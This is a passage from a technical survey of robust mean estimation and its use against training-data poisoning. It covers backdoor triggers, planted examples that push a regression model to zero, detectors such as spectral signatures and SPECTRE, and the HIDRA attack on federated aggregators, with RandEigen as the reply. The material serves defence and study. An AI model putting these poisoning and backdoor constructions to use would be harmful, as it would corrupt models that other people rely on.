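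In one dimension, changing 20 of the 100 averages can move their median no further than about the 30th or 70th percentile of the original averages. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, used this argument to bound the error for many kinds of data. It requires more than twice as many groups as bad points, so more than 40 here. For Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, ignoring sampling error, the largest shifts are:

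| Groups | Points per group | Largest share of spoiled groups | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 50% | unlimited |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10 | 20% | 0.17 |
| 200 | 5 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 0.05 |

For Gaussian data, grouping only does harm, because groups of 10 can turn 2% bad points into 20% bad averages. Grouping helps with skewed or heavy-tailed data, where the median of the raw points may be far from the mean. The group averages are distributed more symmetrically, so their median is closer to the mean.

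This trade-off limits the accuracy of median of means. In groups of m points, the remaining skewness causes an error of order 1/m, and the attacker causes one of order ε√m. The two are equal when m is about ε^(−2/3), which gives an error of order ε^(2/3). De Juan and Mazuelas proved that median of means can do no better on light-tailed data that may be skewed, while the best estimators reach ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, these rates are 0.046 and 0.021. If only the variance is finite, median of means has an error of order √ε, which is the best possible.

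The example also works in many dimensions. Suppose that before the attack, at most one of the 100 averages was further than r from the true mean in any direction. After the attack, at most 21 are. If another point also has at most 21 averages further than r from it in every direction, then at least 58 averages are within r of both points along the line between them, so the two points are within 2r of each other.

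The published proofs need far more groups than this. Depersin and Lecué require 300 groups for every bad point, so 20 bad points among 1,000 would require 6,000 groups, more than there are points. If the fraction of bad points is small enough, a number of groups proportional to εn + log(1/β) handles both problems. For data with variance at most 1 in every direction, Kamath gives the error as order √(d/n) + √(log(1/β)/n) + √ε.

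Later work removed the need for groups. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) reweight the data points directly and compute one top eigenvector per step. Their methods can ignore slightly more points than the attacker controls, plus about log(3/β) more to allow for extreme values in the uncorrupted data, where β is the failure probability. With 20 bad points and β = 0.001, the extra allowance is 9 points. The total number of ignored points must stay below a third of the data.

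These methods are also more accurate when the tails are lighter, and the analyst doesn't need to know how light they are. If the p-th power of the distance from the mean has a finite average along every direction, the error from corruption is of order ε^(1−1/p). At ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 for p = 2, where only the variance is finite, and 0.03 for p = 4. The improvement requires either that the analyst know the clean covariance matrix or that the variance be the same in every direction. For a general unknown covariance, the guaranteed error is still of order √ε.

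## What fast estimators still cannot match

For Gaussian data with a known covariance matrix, the Tukey median's error from corruption is of order ε, the best order any estimator can achieve. The filter and other fast methods guarantee only order ε√log(1/ε) against an attacker who replaces points. The extra factor grows slowly as ε shrinks, from about 1.5 at ε = 0.1 to 2.1 at ε = 0.01 and 3.7 at one bad point in a million.

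These orders leave out constants. Assuming unlimited data, the table gives actual numbers for the earlier attack, which deletes one tail and adds points on the other side while keeping the variance at 1.

| ε | √log(1/ε) | Unavoidable error | Bound for the Tukey median | Error the variance test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
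| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0068 |

The errors in the last column are larger than the unavoidable ones by a factor of almost exactly √log(1/ε). At ε = 0.1 the attack causes less error than the proven bound for the Tukey median, and at ε = 0.01 only slightly more, so the gap matters mainly when the corrupted fraction is very small.

### Matching the moments of a Gaussian

The variance test misses the attack because the altered data have the same mean and variance as a clean Gaussian centred in the wrong place. The third moment, the average of the cubes, would expose it, since the data have a spike on one side and no tail on the other. Checking higher moments is hard in high dimensions, because 10,000 coordinates have about 170 billion different products of three, and a cleverer attacker can make those look normal too.

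Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved that this defeats a large class of fast algorithms, called statistical query algorithms. These algorithms have no access to individual data points. They can only obtain the average of a bounded function over the data distribution, such as the share of points beyond a boundary, to within a small tolerance. The class includes the filter and most other standard methods in machine learning. Estimating such an average to within γ from real data takes about 1/γ² points.

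Their proof hides an attack in one unknown direction:

1. Choose a distribution A on the line whose first m moments equal those of a standard Gaussian with mean 0. An attacker must also be able to produce A from a Gaussian with mean δ by changing a fraction ε of it.
2. Pick a direction v at random in d dimensions. Let the data follow A along v and a standard Gaussian in every perpendicular direction.
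3. Ask an algorithm to tell these data from clean standard Gaussian data.

In the clean case the true mean is 0, and in the attacked case it is δ away along v. Any estimator with an error below δ/2 could tell the two cases apart. The attack in the table is an example with m = 2 and, at ε = 0.1, δ = 0.39. To match more moments, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart start from the shifted Gaussian and add a small polynomial to its density near the centre. When ε is small enough, the attacker can shift the mean by a hundred times the corrupted fraction and still match about log^(1/4)(1/ε) moments.

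Moments up to the m-th contain no information about v. Projecting the data onto another direction doesn't help much either, because the projection mixes A with Gaussian noise. If t is the cosine of the angle between that direction and v, the projection's difference from a Gaussian shrinks like t^(m+1). For a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, t is about 0.01, so with m = 3 the difference is of order 10⁻⁸.

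There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular candidates for v, and an imprecise query can rule out only a few of them. An algorithm therefore needs either an enormous number of queries or an accuracy of about d^(−(m+1)/4), the square root of the difference along a typical direction. With m = 3 in 10,000 dimensions, that accuracy would take about d², or 10⁸, data points. Because m grows as ε shrinks, no fixed power of d and 1/ε is enough to reach an error of order ε. The Tukey median needs only about d/ε² points, so far fewer points contain the necessary information.

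### What the lower bound leaves open

The theorem describes what happens as ε approaches zero. For any fixed ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm with an error of order ε whose running time is polynomial in d, with an exponent of order √log(1/ε). The algorithm extends the filter to higher moments. If enough moments look Gaussian along some direction, the estimated mean along that direction must be within order ε of the true mean. The algorithm then searches the few remaining directions exhaustively.

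The exponent in the lower bound grows even more slowly. The quantity log^(1/4)(1/ε) is only 1.5 at ε = 0.01 and reaches 4 only when ε is about 10⁻¹¹¹. The theorem also does not specify its constants, so it does not rule out a practical algorithm with error of order ε at the corruption levels analysts usually worry about.

It also does not cover algorithms that compare individual points. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) notes that similar evidence exists for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the whole sample, which can combine several points at once. Researchers often treat the failure of such polynomials as a sign that no fast algorithm exists.

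The failure of low-degree polynomials can be a misleading sign that a problem is hard. Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, study data that either spread out in every direction or have a small fraction of points on one line through the origin. They construct a case in which many moments match exactly and low-degree polynomials fail to tell the two apart. A simple algorithm still can, by drawing a modest number of points and looking for two on the same line through the origin, and it works even when the data are noisy.

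This trick does not work for robust mean estimation, where the attacked data are spread smoothly and have no such coincidences. Jia and Vijayaraghavan point out that researchers believe it is hard to find a single non-Gaussian direction in otherwise Gaussian data. Their example weakens the general argument that matching moments imply hardness, but it does not provide a better estimator.

### Evidence from tightly knit groups in networks

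In *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, Hopkins and Li (2019) looked for evidence of a limit that applies to every polynomial-time algorithm. They assumed only that, in the clean data, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is at most 1 along every direction. With unlimited computing time, the best error is then of order ε^(3/4), but fast algorithms that use no further structure reach only order √ε.

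Statistical query bounds cannot explain this gap, because they count queries but not the time spent processing the answers. A simple algorithm can achieve the best error with a polynomial number of fairly imprecise queries, but it takes exponential time to compute an estimate from the answers.

Hopkins and Li instead start from the small-set expansion problem. In a network, the expansion of a group of nodes is the probability that one random step from a random member leaves the group, so a tightly knit group has low expansion. The problem is to decide whether some group of a given small size has expansion near 0 or all groups of that size have expansion near 1. Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer conjectured that this is NP-hard.

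Hopkins and Li turn a network into data by using the leading eigenvectors of its random walk to assign a vector to each node. A random walk tends to stay inside a tightly knit group, so the group's members get similar vectors far from the overall mean and look like a cluster of outliers. If the network has no such group, no small fraction of the vectors can influence the mean much. A fast method for certifying that no small fraction of a dataset has much influence on its mean would therefore solve the network problem.

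Checking moments is hard for the same reason. If the conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish a dataset whose first hundred moments behave like a Gaussian's in every direction from one with a very large fourth moment in some direction.

These results block the certification step that existing algorithms rely on, but an estimator might not need to certify anything. For estimation itself, Hopkins and Li use a stronger conjecture, in which the network has at most one tightly knit group. They show that if it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an error below order √ε for all datasets in which removing a fraction ε barely moves the mean. They call this conjecture nonstandard, so the result is weaker evidence.

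An analyst who knows more about the clean data can avoid this obstacle. If the covariance matrix is known, the reweighting methods of the previous section already reach ε^(3/4). Fast algorithms can also reach it for distributions whose moment bounds have a short, checkable proof. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports that such proofs now exist for all sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. This is consistent with the hardness result because sub-Gaussian distributions have bounds on every moment, not just the first hundred.

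### Attackers who can only add points

The gap for Gaussian data disappears if the attacker cannot delete anything. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order ε against an attacker who sees the clean sample and then adds points. The guarantee also covers Huber contamination, where the attacker must choose the distribution of the added points before seeing the sample.

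The ordinary filter checks one direction at a time, so an attacker can hide bad points among the clean points that lie far out along that direction. Checking many directions together makes this harder. For example, a bad point 1.73 units from the centre along each of 20 perpendicular directions looks ordinary along any one of them, because 8% of clean points lie further out. But its squared distance from the centre across all 20 is about 60, and only about seven clean points in a million exceed that.

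The 2017 algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Find the k directions with the most variance, where k is of order log(1/ε). If the variance in all of them exceeds 1 by more than a multiple of ε, remove points that lie far out across the k directions together, and repeat.
2. Otherwise, use the sample mean in every direction outside these k. The excess variance there is at most of order ε, so the error is too.
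3. Within the k directions, take the ordinary median along a fine grid of directions. Each median confines the true mean to a slab about 2.5ε thick. Return the centre of the smallest ball that contains the intersection of the slabs.

The grid grows exponentially with k, but k is so small that the total running time is still polynomial in 1/ε. With more computing time, the error can get arbitrarily close to 1.77ε for small ε. No estimator can guarantee an error below 1.25ε. The Tukey median's worst-case error against added points is about 2.5ε, so a polynomial-time algorithm has the better guarantee against this attacker.

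Deletion undermines the second step. Deleting the lowest 1% of a Gaussian sample along some direction moves the mean of the rest by 0.027, more than 1.77ε. For this reason, the algorithm must also limit its own deletions, and it removes at most a fraction of order ε/log(1/ε) of the clean points.

The first version takes about nd² steps for n points in d dimensions, like the ordinary filter in its worst case. The 2023 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues takes about nd steps, plus a term slightly larger than 1/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It draws random directions, favouring those with high variance, and filters along all of them together if they differ enough. If they keep pointing the same way, it sets that direction aside for the final exhaustive search. The same method gave the first polynomial-time algorithm to achieve the best order of error for linear regression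 with Gaussian inputs under Huber contamination.

The table covers Gaussian data with a known covariance matrix. The last two entries in the final column assume that the statistical query bound holds for all fast algorithms.

| Attacker's powers | Sees the sample first | Best order for any estimator | Best order for fast estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding points | No | ε | ε |
| Adding points | Yes | ε | ε |
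| Adding and deleting points | No | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Adding and deleting points | Yes | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |

Fast algorithms lose accuracy here because the attacker can delete points. Letting the attacker see the sample does not change the order of the error.

### Attackers who cannot see the sample

Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that any algorithm that works against an attacker who must choose the corruption in advance can be adapted to work against an attacker with the same powers who sees the data first. The adapted method collects a much larger sample and runs the algorithm on a small random part of it. The attacker can exploit coincidences in the full sample but does not know which points the algorithm will use.

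The required sample size grows polynomially but can be very large. For an algorithm that uses n points, the proof requires a sample of order n⁴, multiplied by further factors. Some increase is necessary. Suppose we want to estimate how many values a uniform distribution has, up to a million. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about a thousand points are enough if the attacker deletes points without seeing the sample, because the number can be estimated from the repeated values. An attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats, which raises the requirement to about a million points.

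How much the attacker gains from seeing the data depends on the task. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds almost no gain in deciding between two known distributions, since a slight change in ε makes up for the difference. In regression, which predicts a response from inputs, the gain can be large. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) lets the false responses depend on the inputs and finds a super-polynomial gap between the best fast methods and the best possible ones. Earlier work with responses corrupted independently of the inputs had found at most quadratic gaps.

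Another way to measure the attacker's influence is to compare the estimate with what it would have been on the clean sample. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, proved that if an estimator has the best order of accuracy on clean Gaussian data, an attacker who replaces a fraction ε of the sample can move the estimate by at least order ε + √(εd/n). The second term arises even if the attacker only replaces random points with fresh clean ones. A slow estimator matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, but its fast counterpart has a worse guarantee.

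Stricter limits on the attacker can make the error from corruption vanish as the sample grows. In mean-shift contamination, each bad point comes from a Gaussian with the usual spread and a centre the attacker chooses, as when an attacker can change what an instrument measures but not the instrument's random noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, give the first efficient algorithm that finds the mean to any desired accuracy in this setting, even with a constant fraction of bad points.

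The Huber attack that makes two Gaussians indistinguishable fails here because it requires all the bad points to lie on one side of a sharp boundary, and Gaussian noise would scatter some of them across it.

Kalavasis and colleagues use the Fourier transform to exploit noise whose distribution is known. The average of a wave over the data equals its average over the centres multiplied by a known factor for the noise. Dividing by that factor recovers information about the centres, most of which sit exactly at the true mean. But the factor may be tiny. At frequency 5 it is 0.074 for noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and measuring an average to that precision takes about 180 points. For Gaussian noise the factor is 0.0000037, which requires about 70 billion points. Their polynomial-time guarantee therefore covers Laplace noise but not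 Gaussian. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) examines which other clean distributions allow the error to vanish.

In regression, an attacker who corrupts responses without regard to the inputs can do even less damage. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) notes that the error can then go to zero even if most responses are corrupted, although fast algorithms may need more data than slow ones.

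### Assuming less about the clean data

Weaker assumptions about the clean data usually increase the error more than the limits of fast algorithms do. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order √ε. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, or ten times ε, whereas the factor √log(1/ε) from fast algorithms is only 2.1. The filter already achieves order √ε, so more computing time would improve only the constant.

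The table gives orders of error at ε = 0.01 with all constants set to 1.

| Clean data | Any algorithm | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance, attacker only adds points | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian, known covariance, attacker replaces points | 0.01 | 0.021 |
| Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Bounded fourth moments, unknown covariance | 0.032 | 0.1 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | 0.1 | 0.1 |

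For sub-Gaussian data in general, the best possible order of error is ε√log(1/ε), even in one dimension and against an attacker who can only add points. This is because a lopsided clean distribution may have a small cluster of genuine points far out on one side, which the analyst cannot tell from an attack.

Symmetry removes this ambiguity, but the fast algorithms need further assumptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues extend their 2017 result to symmetric sub-Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every direction, provided the data are dense enough near the centre for the ordinary median to work along each direction. The 2023 algorithm requires similar conditions, including one on how tightly distances concentrate when measured along many directions together. The Tukey median's guarantee also covers many elliptical distributions with much heavier tails.

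The gap is larger when the covariance matrix is unknown. The Tukey median doesn't use the covariance, and for Gaussian data with variance at most 1, the number of points it needs is proportional to d. Fast algorithms appear to need about d² points to get an error well below √ε, according to lower bounds for statistical queries and low-degree polynomials that the 2023 paper cites. In 10,000 dimensions, that is 100 million points instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and factors that depend on ε.

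An attacker can disguise a direction in which the clean data hardly vary. Adding a few points far out on both sides, placed symmetrically, brings the variance there back to 1 and keeps the third moment at zero. An algorithm then has to find the direction from fourth or higher moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this construction to show that statistical query algorithms need nearly d² points even to estimate the covariance to within a factor of two. The result holds even under Huber contamination, where the attacker can add points but not delete them.

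With enough data, the 2017 methods reach an error of order ε for a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance if the attacker can only add points. But their running time includes a factor of (1/ε)^(log⁴(1/ε)), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the factor is about 10²⁸ at ε = 0.1 and 10⁹⁰⁰ at ε = 0.01.

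## Using robust means to train models on poisoned data

Training a machine-learning model involves repeated averaging, so a method that protects an average from poisoned data can also protect training. A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on each training example. The gradient of an example's loss is a vector, with one entry per parameter, that points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. In a typical training step, the computer averages the gradients of many examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

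An attacker who plants examples controls some of those gradients and can distort their average. Replacing the ordinary mean with a robust one limits how far the attacker can move the parameters in each step. The dimension here is the number of parameters, which ranges from a few hundred in a simple model to many billions in a language model, so an error that grows with the dimension would make the protection worthless.

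### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, first considered using a robust mean in every training step. But the filter, which removes points responsible for excess variance, takes longer than a training step and rarely removed anything when they ran it repeatedly. Their algorithm, Sever, therefore filters only after training has settled:

1. Train the model on all the remaining examples in the usual way.
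2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component along that direction.
5. If the variance is above a threshold, remove high-scoring examples with the filter's random cutoff and return to step 1. Otherwise, keep the model.

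When training finishes, the gradients of all the examples average to about zero. If planted examples have distorted the model, the clean gradients alone do not average to zero, so the planted gradients must cancel them. With one planted example for every ten clean ones, the average planted gradient must be ten times as long as the average clean gradient and point the opposite way. A small group of gradients that far out on one side raises the variance.

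Such an attack can be hard to detect in linear regression. Suppose each clean example has 500 inputs x drawn from a standard Gaussian, and a response y = w\*·x, where w\* is an unknown vector of length 1. The model predicts w·x and its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is x(w·x − y). For every ten clean examples, the attacker adds one whose inputs are 6.67 × w\* and whose response is −1.5. These added examples, which follow a method from the Sever paper, make w = 0 the best fit, so the trained model predicts zero for every input.

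The planted inputs have length 6.67, while clean ones have length about 22, so a check for distant inputs would remove clean examples first. The planted responses don't stand out either, since 13% of clean ones are further from zero. At w = 0 the planted gradients have length 10, and about two thirds of the clean gradients are longer. But the planted gradients all point along w\*, where the variance is 11.8, and it is 0.9 in every other direction. Along w\*, each planted example scores 100, and fewer than 0.2% of clean examples score higher.

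Sever's guarantee requires a large enough clean sample and clean gradients whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, whatever the parameters. With probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss has length at most order σ√ε, plus any error left by imperfect training. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. If the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is a global minimum, the true loss is also close to the lowest possible. For a neural network, the guarantee ensures only that the true loss is nearly flat at the returned parameters, which can also be true of a poor model.

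The theory can require far more data than anyone has. For linear regression, one theorem in the paper requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, where d is the number of input variables and ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted. With 500 input variables and a tenth of the data corrupted, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ examples if the constant is 1, while the researchers' test used 5,000.

### Tests on drug and spam data

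In the experiments, Sever removed a fixed share of the examples in each of a few rounds instead of using the random cutoff. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared it with methods that discard examples with distant inputs, large losses or large gradients, and with a method that fits models to random subsets of the data.

The first real dataset contained 4,084 compounds, each described by 410 numbers, and the task was to predict a compound's activity against a protein. The researchers added outliers equal to 10% of the clean data. Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods. Without outliers, the error was 1.23. Most of the other methods did worse than no defence because they mainly removed clean examples, which gave the outliers more influence.

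The second dataset consisted of emails from the company Enron, with 4,137 training examples and 5,116 features. A classifier trained on the clean emails mislabelled 3% of new ones. With 1% poison, Sever's error was at most 7.3% against every attack tried, while the other methods' worst errors were between 13.4% and 20.5%.

With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%, though its error stayed below 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks. In the other six, the classifier at first labelled some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and their scores were low. After Sever removed the first batch of poison and retrained, the classifier mislabelled these emails, and they skewed the classifier. A third round of filtering brought the error on all six attacks down to 7.4% or less.

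Sever worked on the emails even though the dataset had more features than examples, a case its theory doesn't cover. But testing Sever against more attacks can't show that an untried attack would fail.

### Certificates for one dataset

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated an upper limit on the damage that any attack on a given dataset could do. They studied a defender who discards examples outside some permitted region and then trains a classifier on the rest.

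Suppose the attacker adds εn examples to n clean ones. Pick any fixed model and add up two quantities:

(its average loss on the clean data) + ε × (its largest loss on any permitted example).

No attack can raise this fixed model's total loss, divided by n, above the bound. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so the bound also applies to the trained model, whose loss on the clean examples alone is lower still. Because the bound holds for any fixed model, an algorithm searches for the one that gives the lowest bound. It repeatedly finds the permitted example on which the current model has the highest loss, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The examples it finds also form an actual attack, which shows how close an attacker can get to the bound.

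The resulting certificate is approximate because it assumes that performance on the training data carries over to new data, and that discarding clean examples outside the permitted region makes little difference.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a defender who knows the true centre of each class and discards examples far from it. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have many irrelevant features, which let an attacker do harm with examples close enough to the centre to be kept.

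A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, the two image datasets were still certifiably safe. With 30%, the attacker could move the estimated centres, which also moved the permitted region, and the error on handwritten digits rose to 40%. The discarding rule itself therefore needs a robust mean.

Sever's guarantee covers any data that meet its conditions but leaves the constants unspecified, while a certificate gives a usable number for one dataset and one defence. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) extends certificates to standard training procedures with no defence, and makes them exact rather than approximate. It encodes the whole training process as an optimisation problem with both continuous and whole-number unknowns. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so exact certification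 is likely to take a lot of computation for large models.

### Backdoors and learned features

Sever and the 2017 certificates address attacks that make a model less accurate overall. In a backdoor attack, the model works normally unless an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a coloured pixel in an image. To plant the backdoor, the attacker typically takes images of one class, adds the trigger, and labels them as another class.

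*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studied such attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. In some cases, adding 250 poisoned images to one label made a network misclassify more than 90% of test images with the trigger. Defences based on robust training, including Sever, did not reliably find the poisoned images.

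Looking for excess variance in the raw images did not work either, because a one-pixel trigger adds little variance compared with the differences among ordinary images. But a network that has learned the backdoor amplifies the trigger, since the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Tran and colleagues therefore trained a network on all the data and examined its features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image. For each label, they found the direction in which the features varied most and removed the images furthest out along it, taking out 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images. They then trained a new network on the rest.

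In one test, adding 500 poisoned car images labelled "cat" raised the largest singular value of the features, which measures their spread in the direction where they vary most, from 1,017 to 1,884. In most tests the method removed all or nearly all the poison, and the new network misclassified triggered images about as rarely as one trained on clean data. In the worst reported case, it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

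Their supporting lemma assumes that clean and poisoned images each have standard deviation at most σ in every direction. The top direction then separates the two groups if their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the fraction of the label's images that are poisoned. The required distance grows as the poisoned group shrinks, from 7.7σ when a tenth of the images are poisoned to 24σ when a hundredth are. Because σ must cover every direction, it is set by the direction in which the data spread most, even if the poison lies in another.

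Attackers can also keep the two groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images whose features resembled those of the target class. There were 100 poisoned images among 800, and the method flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the method found almost half of the poisoned images.

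### Estimating the clean covariance first

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the features of poisoned images often differ from those of clean images in a direction where clean features hardly vary. Suppose the clean features have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and 2.5% of the images are poisoned and lie 10 units out along the second axis. The poisoned images raise the variance along that axis to about 3.4. The first axis still has by far the most variance, and the poisoned images look ordinary along it.

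If the defender knew the clean covariance matrix, they could solve this by whitening, which rescales the data so that the clean part has variance 1 in every direction. The poisoned direction would then have variance 3.4 and stand out. Whitening with the ordinary covariance matrix of all the data doesn't work as well, because it gives every direction variance 1, including the poisoned one.

SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance with the robust method from 2016, which needs on the order of d²/ε² points. The network has 4,096 features and each label has only about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first keeps only the directions with the most variance, at most about 100 of them. It then estimates the mean and covariance robustly, whitens the data, and uses the method of Dong and colleagues to score each image along many directions at once. It removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network.

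The table shows how often the trigger still worked in the new network. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contains one of three trigger pixels, which spreads the poison over several directions. The attacker uses all three pixels at test time.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
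| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 97% | 0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 98% | 98% | 0.4% |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 91% | 92% | 0% |

Against 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger, the earlier defence made matters worse by removing clean images and leaving the poisoned ones in place. Hayase and colleagues also tested which parts of SPECTRE mattered by removing them. SPECTRE found none of the same 125 images without whitening, 51 when whitening used the ordinary covariance matrix, and 124 when it used the robust one.

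Later tests were less consistent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied SPECTRE to small synthetic training sets that stand in for large real ones. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%. Attacks have also spread to models that process computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

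### Training spread over many machines

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each sends an update, such as a gradient computed from its own data, and the server averages the updates. A malicious participant can send any vector, so it has more direct control than an attacker who can only plant training examples. Researchers call such malicious participants Byzantine and the rule that combines the updates an aggregator.

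Many aggregators, such as the coordinate-wise median, work on one coordinate at a time, so their errors grow with √d. If the clean updates are known only to have variance 1 in every direction, these aggregators have error of order √(εd), while an aggregator based on the variance in every direction has error of order √ε. For a model with a million parameters, the first error is roughly 1,000 times larger.

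*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives bounds that also account for the amount of data on each machine. When each machine averages the gradients of n examples, the clean updates vary less, and the coordinate-wise median's error from corruption falls to order ε√(d/n). More data per machine can therefore offset part of the √d factor.

Variance-based aggregators lost their advantage in practice because implementations did not search all the parameters together, as Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) observed in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*. The covariance matrix of a model with 262,144 parameters has about 69 billion entries, so the implementations split each update into chunks of about 1,000 coordinates and filtered each chunk separately. An attacker can cause an error of order √ε in every chunk, and over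 262 chunks these errors combine to about 16 times the error in one.

The HIDRA attack keeps the malicious updates just inside the filter's threshold in every chunk. With a fifth of the updates corrupted, it lowered the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks on the same defences had lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

Power iteration can find the direction of greatest variance among updates without computing their covariance matrix. With 100 updates of 262,144 numbers each, one multiplication takes about a twentieth of a second at a billion steps per second. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental because robust aggregation requires finding this direction, and standard routines take order d³ steps to do so for updates of d numbers. Since power iteration avoids those routines, their attack defeats filtering in chunks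 but doesn't defeat filtering in general.

### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes RandEigen, a method that doesn't need chunks. RandEigen projects the updates onto random directions, about 1,250 for a model of this size, and filters them in that smaller space. The projection roughly preserves the distances between updates. Filtering stops when removing more updates no longer changes the largest variance, so there is no fixed threshold for HIDRA to exploit.

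The table gives the accuracy of the trained models when a fifth of the participants carry out the HIDRA attack. The first two tasks are image classification with 100 participants. The third, with 20 participants, is judging the sentiment of sentences using BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters.

| Aggregator | Handwritten digits | Clothing images | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
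| Ordinary mean, no attack | 94.5% | 81.1% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary mean | 10.0% | 8.8% | 44.8% |
| Filter in chunks | 9.8% | 10.1% | 43.7% |
| RandEigen | 93.4% | 76.8% | 92.7% |

On the image tasks, RandEigen also took about 2 seconds per training step, compared with more than 35 for the filter run in chunks. In ordinary centralised training, it also cut the success rate of two targeted attacks on handwritten digits from over 85% to below 5%. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

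These results are stronger than the theory behind them. Lee and colleagues prove an error bound of √20 × (2/ε + 2) standard deviations for ε up to 1/12. The bound is 116 standard deviations at ε = 1/12 and 903 at ε = 0.01, so it gets worse as the attacker gets weaker, whereas the original filter's bound shrinks like √ε. The 2019 algorithm of Dong and colleagues already had a running time of about nd and an error bound that doesn't depend on the dimension, although Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first aggregator with both. RandEigen's practical advantage is that it doesn't need the clean variance in advance.

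Random projection may also make other aggregators practical. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) notes that distance-based aggregators take up a larger share of each training round as models grow, and proposes compressing the updates before combining them.

### How large the √d gap is in practice

Some papers on federated learning prove error bounds for the coordinate-wise median that don't include the dimension. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), for example, bounds the error by a multiple of the total spread of the honest updates over all directions, and this multiple depends only on the numbers of honest and malicious participants. This is consistent with the factor of √d, which appears when the error is compared with the spread in the widest single direction.

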